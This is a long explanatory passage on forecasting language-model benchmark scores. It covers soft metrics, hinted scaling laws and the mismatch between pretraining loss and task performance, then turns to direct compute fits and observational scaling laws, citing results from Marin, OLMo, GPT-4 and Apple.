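A soft metric is a continuous measure that changes even while a model's score stays at chance. Marin used two soft metrics to forecast the Delphi ladder's benchmark scores, the log-probability of the answer options for MMLU and the bits per byte of a written solution for HumanEval and GSM8K.

A scaling law predicts the soft metric from compute, and a sigmoid converts that metric to the benchmark's usual score. This score is accuracy on MMLU, the share of problems solved in one attempt on HumanEval, and the share of exactly matching answers on GSM8K. Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs score near chance, so they can provide data for fitting the scaling law but almost none for fitting the sigmoid. Marin fitted the sigmoid to models from outside the ladder. Its evaluations include Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 2 and 3, the Allen Institute's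 OLMo 2 and an earlier Marin model.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the procedure on GSM8K with these formulas:

bits per byte = E + A × C^(−α)

accuracy = σ(b₀ + b₁ × bits per byte)

When they fitted both to the smallest Delphi models alone, the forecast was almost flat at zero, and its error for the largest model was 16 to 24 percentage points. A soft metric doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the sigmoid is still fitted only to near-zero scores.

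Adding eleven outside models fixed the sigmoid, but when the researchers held out enough of the larger Delphi models, small errors in the predicted bits per byte still led to a poor accuracy forecast. So forecasting the largest model's pretraining loss with an error of 0.2%, as Marin did, does not guarantee an accurate score forecast.

### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues proposed making the benchmark easier. They gave small models varying amounts of help with each problem and extrapolated to a large model without help. A number H measures the help, and H = 0 is the original benchmark. They tested three kinds of hint:

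- In truncation, the prompt contains the beginning of a correct solution, and H is the fraction shown.
- In masking, the prompt contains the whole solution with random words hidden, and H is the fraction left visible.
- In logit mixing, a stronger model called the teacher helps to choose each token. Both models give every possible token a raw score, or logit, and the software adds H times the teacher's logit to the small model's.

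The researchers removed the final answer from the solutions they used for truncation and masking, so that a model could not simply copy it.

The Delphi models' GSM8K scores rose smoothly as hints revealed more of the solution. Without hints, models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs scored close to zero. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at every hint level.

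The researchers described all these scores with one law:

score = max(F, l + (a − l) × σ(β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃))

F is the flat score of models that cannot yet do the task, and l and a are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. In this law, hints can substitute for compute. If β₁ is 1.2 and β₂ is 4.8, for example, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 100. Small models with hints can therefore show the part of the curve that larger models will reach without them, provided the ratio of β₂ to β₁ stays the same.

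On the Delphi ladder, logit mixing worked best. The teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the correct solution in its prompt and was asked to solve the problem another way. The researchers fitted the law to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and forecast the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³ FLOPs to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. The forecast from a sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs.

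Over nine fits, each with a different number of small models, the hinted forecast had an average error of 3.3 points, so its accuracy did not depend on one lucky choice of models. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from a fit to models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute.

For the chat models, the researchers averaged a forecast from truncation and one from masking. They tested Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma-3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Including Delphi, they forecast the score of a family's largest model in 19 cases, and the forecast with hints was more accurate than the standard sigmoid's in 17. The median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 with the sigmoid. For the Qwen2.5 model that the sigmoid had predicted would score near 100%, the forecast with hints was off by 3.0 points.

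Part of this accuracy comes from errors that cancel. On Delphi, when the target used more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, masking alone gave forecasts much too low and truncation alone gave forecasts much too high. The average of the two forecasts was good, but there is no evident reason for the two errors to always be similar in size.

### Which hints carry information

A hint helps a forecast only if models that all score zero respond to it differently. The researchers show this with a deliberately useless hint, in which the software submits the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model answer. The score is then:

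score with hint = H + (1 − H) × score without hint

Two models that score zero without the hint have identical scores at every H, even if one is much closer to solving the problems. The researchers prove that no forecast from such data can beat the best forecast from the original scores. Another approach, similar to Hu and colleagues' method, counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. It was generally better than the standard sigmoid but worse than averaging truncation and masking.

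Logit mixing can reverse the order of models. On AIME, the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate levels of help. The smaller models' logits were closer together, so adding the teacher's had more effect. At H = 1, when a model and the teacher preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice became the most likely token 51% of the time for the 500-million-parameter model and 37% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match the small model's reduced the forecasting error for the largest Qwen2.5 model from 6.4 to 4.8 points. The researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

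Hints also make weak models easier to compare. The researchers ranked seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME. A ranking from one attempt per problem with truncation hints was about as accurate as one from five attempts without hints. Ranking the models by their loss on the correct solutions was less accurate, and on Humanity's Last Exam it was slightly worse than chance. The models came from several families, so this result doesn't rule out using loss within one ladder.

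### Limits of the hinted forecasts

The Delphi result required more training runs than the original ladder contained. Most of the ladder's compute budgets had only one model, so the researchers trained two more with different random seeds at each of the seven smallest budgets. They also added two new budgets with three models each. With only the original seeds, the average error over the nine fits was 10.2 points instead of 3.3, which removes much of the advantage over the standard method. A developer planning a hinted forecast therefore needs repeated runs.

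Delphi was the only real scaling ladder in the study. The chat models in a family can differ in training as well as size, and the researchers can't tell how much of the error comes from differences in training. They also made their forecasts after the largest models already existed, and chose the form of the law after examining scores across whole families. A forecast registered before training a new model would be a stronger test.

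Logit mixing needs a strong teacher that shares the small models' tokenizer. The researchers found one for Delphi, but for the chat models they had to use a larger model from the same family. These teachers sometimes referred to the hint in their answers, and using them instead of truncation and masking produced poor forecasts.

All three methods, as the researchers used them, also need correct solutions with readable reasoning. GSM8K comes with solutions, but for AIME the researchers generated them mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and for Humanity's Last Exam with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They used only 176 of that exam's 2,500 questions, partly because each needed a correct solution. That requirement excludes questions that today's strongest models cannot solve, so a developer would need people to write solutions to forecast scores on those.

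## When models with equal loss score differently

Any forecast that converts loss to a score assumes that models with equal loss have equal abilities. If that is false, the forecast score can be wrong even when the predicted loss is exact.

Loss is an average, so models with equal loss can have different strengths. Suppose a test text is 90% news and 10% arithmetic. One model has a loss of 2.0 nats on both parts, and another has 1.9 on the news and 2.9 on the arithmetic. Both average 2.0 nats, but the second is much worse at arithmetic. The assumption that models with equal loss score equally holds only if models with the same average also have similar losses on each kind of text.

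### Models trained on the same data

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test which differences between models change the relationship between loss on general text and task loss. They plotted the two losses against each other, averaging task loss over nine multiple-choice benchmarks. Checkpoints from the same training recipe fell along one curve. The researchers then compared recipes that differed in one respect to see whether their checkpoints fell on the same curve.

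Changing the training data moved the curve a long way, and even removing duplicates from the Pile shifted it slightly. Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect. Changing the tokenizer also had little effect, as did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion training tokens.

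| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Most of this gap comes from MMLU, where training on educational web pages helps a great deal. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA.

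According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, models that are trained on the same data and reach the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even if nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. The paper calls this pattern perplexity-capability correspondence and relies on it to draw conclusions about capabilities from pretraining loss alone.

The correspondence is only approximate. The two architectures' task losses differ by 4% when the training data is FineWeb-Edu. On the earlier invented S-curve for a four-option benchmark, which has its midpoint at 1 bit per byte, a 4% difference in loss near the midpoint changes accuracy by about 7 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss and did not test whether accuracy follows it equally well. Their test of optimizers was also narrow because most runs with Adam failed to converge, leaving only the closely related AdamW. They acknowledged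 that a new training method could behave differently.

### Equal loss, same data, different results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, had already found models with equal loss that differed in other ways. They generated text from known probabilities so they could calculate its entropy exactly. They then trained models to fill in a hidden token from the text on both sides, until almost no reducible loss remained. To test each model, they trained a simple linear classifier, known as a linear probe, on its internal values.

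One dataset contained sentences from a random grammar, with an entropy of 3.196 nats per token. The probe had to identify parts of the grammatical structure behind each sentence.

| Model | Loss | Probe accuracy on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 49.2% |
| Training designed to make the model transfer badly | 3.206 | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 39.7% |

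The lookup table had no reducible loss but scored worst. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, and accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss stopped falling.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Flatter models had higher probe accuracy. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the randomness of ordinary training moves a model towards flatter solutions once it has reached the lowest loss.

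These results matter less when a model is tested on a benchmark without further training. A multiple-choice score depends only on the model's probabilities, so two models that give the same probabilities for every question get the same score, even if their internal values differ. The loss of real models is also much further from the entropy of their training text, and two models with equal average loss can give different probabilities on a benchmark.

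Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, found a large difference on ordinary benchmarks. A standard optimizer lowers the average loss over many sources of text, even if the best parameters for one source are far from the best for another. Nexus favours parameters that are close to the best ones for every source. It copies the model, takes a small step on the copy for each batch of text, then uses the copy's total movement to update the real model. Because each step starts where the last one ended, the total movement on average favours directions in which the batches agree.

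The researchers trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same data, one with AdamW alone and one with Nexus added. Adding Nexus lowered the loss only from 1.606 to 1.602 nats but raised the GSM8K score from 44% to 59%. The average over eight benchmarks rose by 3.2 points, although the score on GPQA, a science test, fell by 3.2 points. Another optimizer, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 nats and raised the average by 2.3 points. At that rate, Nexus's reduction of 0.004 nats would have raised the average by only 0.3 points. The effect of Nexus was smaller for models with 1 billion parameters, where the GSM8K score rose from 18% to 20%.

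Differences in architecture can also make models with equal pretraining loss score differently. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens. They varied the number of experts, the subnetworks the model chooses from for each token, from 8 to 256 per layer. Adding experts lowered the pretraining loss and improved scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. On GSM8K, the task loss fell at first but then rose while the pretraining loss was still falling. Among models with equal pretraining loss, those that used more experts for each token were better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning after pretraining did not remove the difference.

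Adding experts to a model without adding training data also reduces the number of tokens per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematical reasoning peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, counting all the experts, while factual recall benefited from a lower ratio. A forecaster who fits a score curve to one ratio could therefore forecast TriviaQA scores well but GSM8K scores poorly.

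*Small-Scale Experiments* preferred pre-norm to post-norm transformers partly because the pre-norm models had lower loss. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared very deep pre-norm models with Keel, a new post-norm design. At one learning rate, the pre-norm model had a slightly lower training loss but Keel scored higher on benchmarks, so anyone choosing by loss would have picked the weaker model.

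Some mismatches are probably noise. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), one of two models with 130 million parameters had a loss 0.017 nats lower than the other, but its average score was 41.7%, compared with 42.0% for the other. Models this small score near chance on several of the seven tasks. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that lower loss went with higher average accuracy across eight models, though the two rankings did not match exactly. The Nexus result is harder to dismiss as noise, because the larger model's task loss fell on all eight benchmarks.

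### Converting loss between datasets

Developers often change their training data between the small runs and the large one. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found a formula for converting losses from one dataset to another:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ is the loss of a model trained and tested on the first dataset. L₁ is the loss of a model with the same number of parameters and training tokens, but trained and tested on the second dataset. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers call the formula a shifted power law because it is a power law between the two reducible losses, L₀ − E₀ and L₁ − E₁.

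The researchers trained 88 models on each of six datasets, one of them entirely code. They related the reducible losses on any two datasets, L₁ and L₂, by the power law L₂ ≈ K·L₁^κ. If L₁ falls as C^(−α), where C is compute, then L₂ falls as C^(−κα). For every pair of datasets, κ was between 0.88 and 1.13, so the reducible losses fell at similar rates. K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72.

The Chinchilla formula changes form under this conversion, because raising a sum of two terms to the power κ does not give another sum of two such terms. The researchers therefore used Kaplan and colleagues' combined formula with an irreducible loss added, which is a special case of the later Skaling law. With this formula, the best model size for a given amount of compute is the same for every dataset.

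A similar formula predicts a model's loss on a second dataset from its loss on the kind of text it was trained on. In this version, E₁ is the loss that a perfect model of the training text would have on the second dataset. A perfect predictor of English web pages would still predict computer code badly, so E₁ can be well above the entropy of the code.

κ was often below 1 for task loss, so each further reduction in pretraining loss lowered the task loss by more than the last. The researchers suggest that benchmark questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late.

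The conversion saves a lot of compute when a developer already has a scaling law for one dataset. With only eight runs on a new dataset, a scaling law fitted from scratch accounted for between 45% and 97.5% of the variation in loss across all 88 runs. The converted law accounted for about 99%, nearly as much as a law fitted to all 88.

Predicting task loss was harder. Brandfonbrener and colleagues forecast the task loss of models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest small run. The best conversion method overall used the loss of a model of the same size trained on another dataset. Its average error was 1.6% on HellaSwag, 2.8% and 6.4% on two parts of MMLU, and 10.2% on ARC-Easy. Extrapolating task loss directly from compute gave errors of 1.7%, 4.4%, 5.9% and 14.3%, respectively, so the conversion helped only modestly. A 10% error in task loss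 is too large for a useful forecast of accuracy on the steep part of an S-curve.

The researchers think poor estimates of the irreducible losses probably cause many of the failures, and they expect the same problem beyond a 20-fold extrapolation. If κ is 1, the formula is a straight line and the irreducible losses enter only as E₁ − K × E₀, so errors in the two can cancel. Otherwise the curve bends most sharply near E₀, where the largest models are.

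### Tasks that do not follow the loss

Even with the training data fixed, the relationship between loss and score may be too irregular to extrapolate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. They transformed the loss so that scores following Gadre's exponential curve would lie on a straight line. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, showed smooth, predictable improvement of this kind. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

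- In inverse scaling, scores get worse as the loss falls.
- In nonmonotonic scaling, scores change direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- In noisy scaling, scores improve overall but vary widely around the trend.
- In trendless scaling, scores have no clear relationship with loss.
- In breakthrough scaling, scores stay low and then rise steeply, so an S-curve fits better than a straight line.

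The 39% measures goodness of fit, not forecasting error, because Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of the curves and did not forecast the scores of held-out large models. Breakthrough tasks count as irregular, but many forecasters already use S-curves and could predict such a task once some models had passed the steep part of the curve. Scores on a task that looks regular among small models can also depart from the trend in larger ones.

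The count also depends on which models were tested. The largest in Gadre's study had 6.9 billion parameters, so some tasks may have shown no trend because they were too hard for all of the models. Lourie and colleagues say that their conclusion applies "under current practice" and that better measurement and fitting may overcome the difficulties.

The choice of validation text, the text used to measure loss, can reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama scored higher than models trained on C4 with the same loss on C4 text. When Lourie and colleagues instead measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored higher at equal loss. RedPajama contains code, while C4 is mostly ordinary web pages, so a C4 model probably has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code. On HellaSwag,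 the two groups followed the same curve of score against loss with C4 as the validation text, but different curves with code.

The same benchmark can also behave differently in two studies. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with 200 checkpoints from DataDecide on ten shared tasks, using C4 as the validation text for both. Trends differed on three tasks. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's results but improved steadily in DataDecide's. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre's results, because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses. MMLU scores improved in both, but the trends differed in shape and amount of noise.

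The studies used different architectures, prompts and numbers of solved examples, and Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer options. A curve from one study may therefore not apply to another study's version of the same benchmark. Some irregular trends also come from faulty tests. The researchers excluded SocialIQA, for example, because Gadre's evaluation software had the wrong answers marked as correct.

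### Overtraining and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of two models. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and trained each to follow instructions. Before this fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the other on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as a fine-tuned checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

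To find the cause, researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. At first, the benefit of extra training was larger than the added damage. Later the damage grew faster than the benefit, so the loss after adding noise fell and then rose. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduced the damage but could also leave the model worse at its new task.

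Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. Some developers already train at ratios close to OLMo-1B's. Meta, for example, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. The ratio at which the decline begins may depend on model size and on how the model is fine-tuned.

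The learning-rate schedule also appears to matter. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes a model sharper (less flat), so later changes to its parameters do more damage. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because it was zero for all of Springer's small models and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), an optimizer that favours flat solutions delayed the decline in models with 60 million parameters. Lowering the learning rate over a shorter period also reduced forgetting.

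Weight decay can have a similar effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of models, varying only weight decay within each group. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better downstream results, but three of the groups contained exceptions. A developer who tunes weight decay only for the lowest loss may therefore not get the best final model.

### Molecules and brain recordings

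The link between loss and usefulness can be much weaker outside ordinary text. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with up to 204 million parameters to fill in hidden characters in strings that describe molecules. The loss fell predictably with more parameters, data and compute. They then tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's energy or its activity against HIV.

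Larger models generally predicted these properties better. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, after which the gains shrank or reversed. The link between pretraining loss and performance was weakest when a single model trained for longer. On 26 of the 36 tasks, linear probe results tended to get worse as the loss fell, and average performance peaked before the model had seen all the data once.

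That model had only 4.87 million parameters, so one pass through its 42.4 billion training tokens already gave it about 8,700 tokens per parameter. This is far more than even OLMo-1B received, which makes the result a poor guide to ordinary language models. But overtraining can't explain why the loss also kept falling on the tasks' own molecules. The models got better at filling in the strings that describe these molecules without getting better at predicting their properties. The flatness measure from Liu and colleagues did not reliably identify the best models either.

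Brain recordings provide a similar example. In *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), a model's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between two checkpoints, but its average score after fine-tuning also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%.

### What a forecaster has to hold fixed

Most importantly, the large model and the models used to fit the score curve should have the same training data, including its mixture and filtering. The forecaster also has to measure every loss on the same text and use the same version of the benchmark, with the same prompt and number of options. The optimizer and architecture should stay the same too, including the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model and the number it uses for each token. Model size has to change in any scaling ladder, but it has very little effect on the relationship between loss and score when the rest of the recipe stays the same.

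A forecast for a fine-tuned model also requires the models to match in tokens per parameter, learning-rate schedule, weight decay and fine-tuning. Otherwise two base models on the same score curve may no longer score equally after fine-tuning.

Forecasters who fit the score curve to other developers' models, as Marin did, can't meet all these conditions. Their forecast of an average score can still be accurate, since the public models Huang and colleagues studied came from different organizations and yet had average scores close to one line. A forecast for a single benchmark is more likely to be wrong, as the effect of Nexus on GSM8K shows.

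A developer who has to change the recipe can train a few small models with the new recipe and check whether they fall on the old curve. If these models score near chance on the benchmark, the developer can compare their task loss instead, but this won't show whether the relationship between task loss and accuracy has changed.

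## Forecasting scores without average loss

Models with equal loss can score differently when their training recipes differ, so some forecasters don't use average loss. Some fit scores directly to training compute, and some infer a model's scores from those of other models. Others use measures of how well a model predicts text that are more detailed than an average.

### GPT-4's programming scores

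OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval as well as its loss. It worked with the pass rate, the probability that a program written by the model solves a given problem. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives this power law:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Hu and colleagues' later law for success rates has the same form, with the number of model parameters in place of compute. Neither law includes an irreducible loss term. OpenAI fitted its law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

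The logarithm of a zero pass rate is infinite, so the method works only on problems that the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. The chart in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* covers the 23 problems in the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for most of the other groups were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

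A benchmark score is usually an average pass rate, not an average of the logarithms of pass rates. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%, but its average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5%. Two models with the same average logarithm can therefore solve quite different shares of a test.

OpenAI also named a task on which extrapolation failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, even if the outcome went the other way. Scores fell as earlier models grew, so a curve fitted to those models would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

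Later work suggests that a thousandfold extrapolation is unusually long for this kind of forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted the pass rate of Pythia-12B, which was trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs, from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful only if the fit included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of Pythia-12B's compute. Adding larger models eventually stopped helping, and the error levelled off at about 10% of the pass rate. OpenAI's choice of problems probably made its extrapolation easier.

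### Back-tests on public models

David Owen ran a broader test in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. He then hid the strongest models' results and forecast them from those of the weaker models, a procedure called back-testing.

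Owen's forecasts still use loss indirectly. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then calculated how much compute would be needed to reach that loss if it were split optimally between the two. Finnveden's 2023 update used a similar measure. Estimating loss helps because developers often don't publish comparable losses, but any error in the scaling law carries over. The method also ignores data quality, so it treats two models of the same size as equal if they trained on the same number of tokens.

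A sigmoid fitted to this scaled compute predicted overall benchmark scores with an average error of 6 percentage points when Owen extrapolated by a factor of ten. The error grew with the distance extrapolated, and the method required data from some models whose scores had already begun to rise. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some, especially multiple-choice tasks, had much larger ones. The forecasts were still more accurate than a guess based on each task's average score.

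Owen also extrapolated beyond the existing models. Owen's central forecast was that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level of 80% at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of scaled compute, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶. The two figures differ by a factor of about eight, even though the forecast is for an average over many tasks.

### A power law in log accuracy

In December 2025, Jakub Krajewski and his co-workers at Apple argued that fitting scores directly to compute works better than a two-step forecast. Their formula in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* is:

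−ln Q = A × C^(−α)

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing gives 0. Suppose a model scores 40% on a four-option test. Its Q is then 0.2, and −ln Q is 1.61. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, models with 10 and 100 times the compute have Q values of 0.45 and 0.67, or accuracies of 59% and 75%. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two coefficients.

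The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to runs with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and about 20 tokens per parameter, then forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over 12 benchmarks, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. When they fitted the average score of ten benchmarks instead, the error was 1.2 points.

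A second version covers models with other ratios of tokens to parameters:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The researchers tested the direct fit on runs that were larger than those used to fit it or had 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio they trained. The average error was 1.8 points, so a direct fit can also forecast scores for moderately overtrained models.

They then compared direct and two-step forecasts:

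| Method | Average error in points | Average error as a percentage of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in log accuracy | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Power law with a bend, fitted to accuracy | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Two steps, with a straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Two steps, with an S-curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 6.4 |

The errors of the two direct methods exactly match their average errors on five multiple-choice tests: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison therefore seems to leave out GSM8K, HumanEval and the other tests that require a written answer.

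The two-step forecasts most likely used task loss, because the paper calls the quantity they used negative log-likelihood and lists it separately from losses on web text. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about forecasts from general loss. In the same experiments, loss on web text tracked accuracy about as closely as task loss did, so using it might not have changed the result much. But a close fit to existing models doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for larger ones.

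The comparison doesn't show how much of the two-step error comes from compounding, which is how Krajewski and his co-workers explain it. They could have checked by putting the large models' measured losses into the score curve and seeing how much error remained.

Chen and colleagues had found the opposite, but their direct fit was a weak baseline with few usable models. Apple had a better formula and many more models, but extrapolated only a short distance. The Allen Institute used its two-step ladder to forecast the scores of models with roughly 80 and 190 times the compute of the ladder's largest run, and nobody has shown that the direct formula would do better at that distance.

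The direct method doesn't solve the problem of models scoring at chance. The researchers estimated the chance level by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, which gave 21.5% on ARC Challenge instead of the expected 25%. They then dropped every run less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy. When they trained another set of models only on C4, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, and the researchers fitted curves only to the eight benchmarks on which models scored clearly above it. A forecaster whose models all score at chance would still need a soft metric or hints.

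Leaving out loss doesn't remove the need to estimate a limit, either. The formula assumes that accuracy reaches 100% with unlimited compute, but some benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly marked questions. Krajewski and his co-workers tried adding a constant:

−ln Q = A × C^(−α) + E

Here E determines the benchmark's ceiling, e^(−E), and is unrelated to the entropy of text. The fitted ceiling was a believable 95% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. On PIQA, including E reduced the forecasting error from 1.9% to 0.3%. But on WebQS, a set of factual questions, the fitted ceiling was 51%, which the researchers thought unlikely to be correct. The models in that fit all scored far below 100%, so they provided little evidence about where scores would level off. The irreducible loss is hard to estimate for the same reason.

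### Scores from other models

A direct fit needs many models trained by one recipe. Observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use public models from many developers instead. The method combines each model's scores on several benchmarks into one or a few numbers that account for most of the differences between models. With a single such number, called capability here, the forecast has two parts:

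capability = θ × log₁₀ C + ν

score = σ(a × capability + b)

The constants a and b describe the benchmark and are the same for every model. θ and ν describe a family of models that share a training recipe. A family with better data may get more capability from the same compute.

Suppose two models from a new family have capabilities of 1 and 2, at 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs. The line predicts a capability of 3 at 10²⁴ FLOPs. If models from other families with a capability of 3 solve 60% of a difficult test, the forecast for the new model is also 60%, even if the two smaller models solve almost none of it. The forecaster still needs the smaller models' scores on easier benchmarks to estimate θ and ν, because compute alone doesn't show whether the new family is more or less efficient than the others.

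This makes the method hard to use for a new architecture or a single training run, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out. Like Marin's score curves, the method also requires other model families with models at least as capable as the one being forecast.

A single capability number leaves out some of the differences between models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* repeated the analysis on a large collection of fine-tuned models. Three numbers accounted for about 95% of the variation in their scores, but only one clearly rose with pretraining compute. A forecast from compute should therefore work best for benchmarks whose scores depend mainly on that number.

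### Measuring how a model follows an expert's solution

General loss gives every token equal weight, including many that have nothing to do with the benchmark. The proxy metrics study, published in May 2026, instead measures how well a model predicts each token of a benchmark solution written by an expert, who can be a person or a stronger model. The model being tested only reads the solution, so the method works even if that model can't solve the problem.

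The researchers defined ten measurements for each token, such as whether the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices. They also defined eight ways of weighting the tokens. Each of the 80 combinations is a proxy metric:

proxy metric = Σ(weight × measurement) / Σ(weight)

Suppose a solution has two common words and two rare ones, and the model's first choice is correct for every word except one of the rare ones. Its unweighted accuracy is 75%. If each common word has a weight of 0.1 and each rare word a weight of 0.9, its weighted accuracy is 55%. The weighted accuracy depends much more on whether the model predicts the less routine parts of the solution.

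In one test, researchers ranked 18 finished models from six families on six difficult benchmarks, including AIME and GPQA. They chose or trained each ranking method on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two. A combination of the 80 metrics had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual scores, compared with 0.36 for loss on web pages. The best single-metric method reached 0.54, so much of the gain came from combining metrics. The test compared existing models, so it doesn't show that anyone can predict a model's score before training it.

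In another test, closer to a forecast made before training, the researchers used small models to predict which of DataDecide's 25 training datasets would produce better 1-billion-parameter models. With one proxy metric, they ordered more than 85% of the pairs of datasets correctly, using about 1/100,000 of a large model's training compute. Ranking the datasets by the small models' benchmark scores required about 10,000 times as much compute for equal accuracy.

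That metric was the best of the 80 in this test, so its measured accuracy is probably somewhat too high. It also predicts only the ranking of datasets, so a developer can use it to choose a dataset but not to forecast the large model's score.

### Forecasts that need the start of the run

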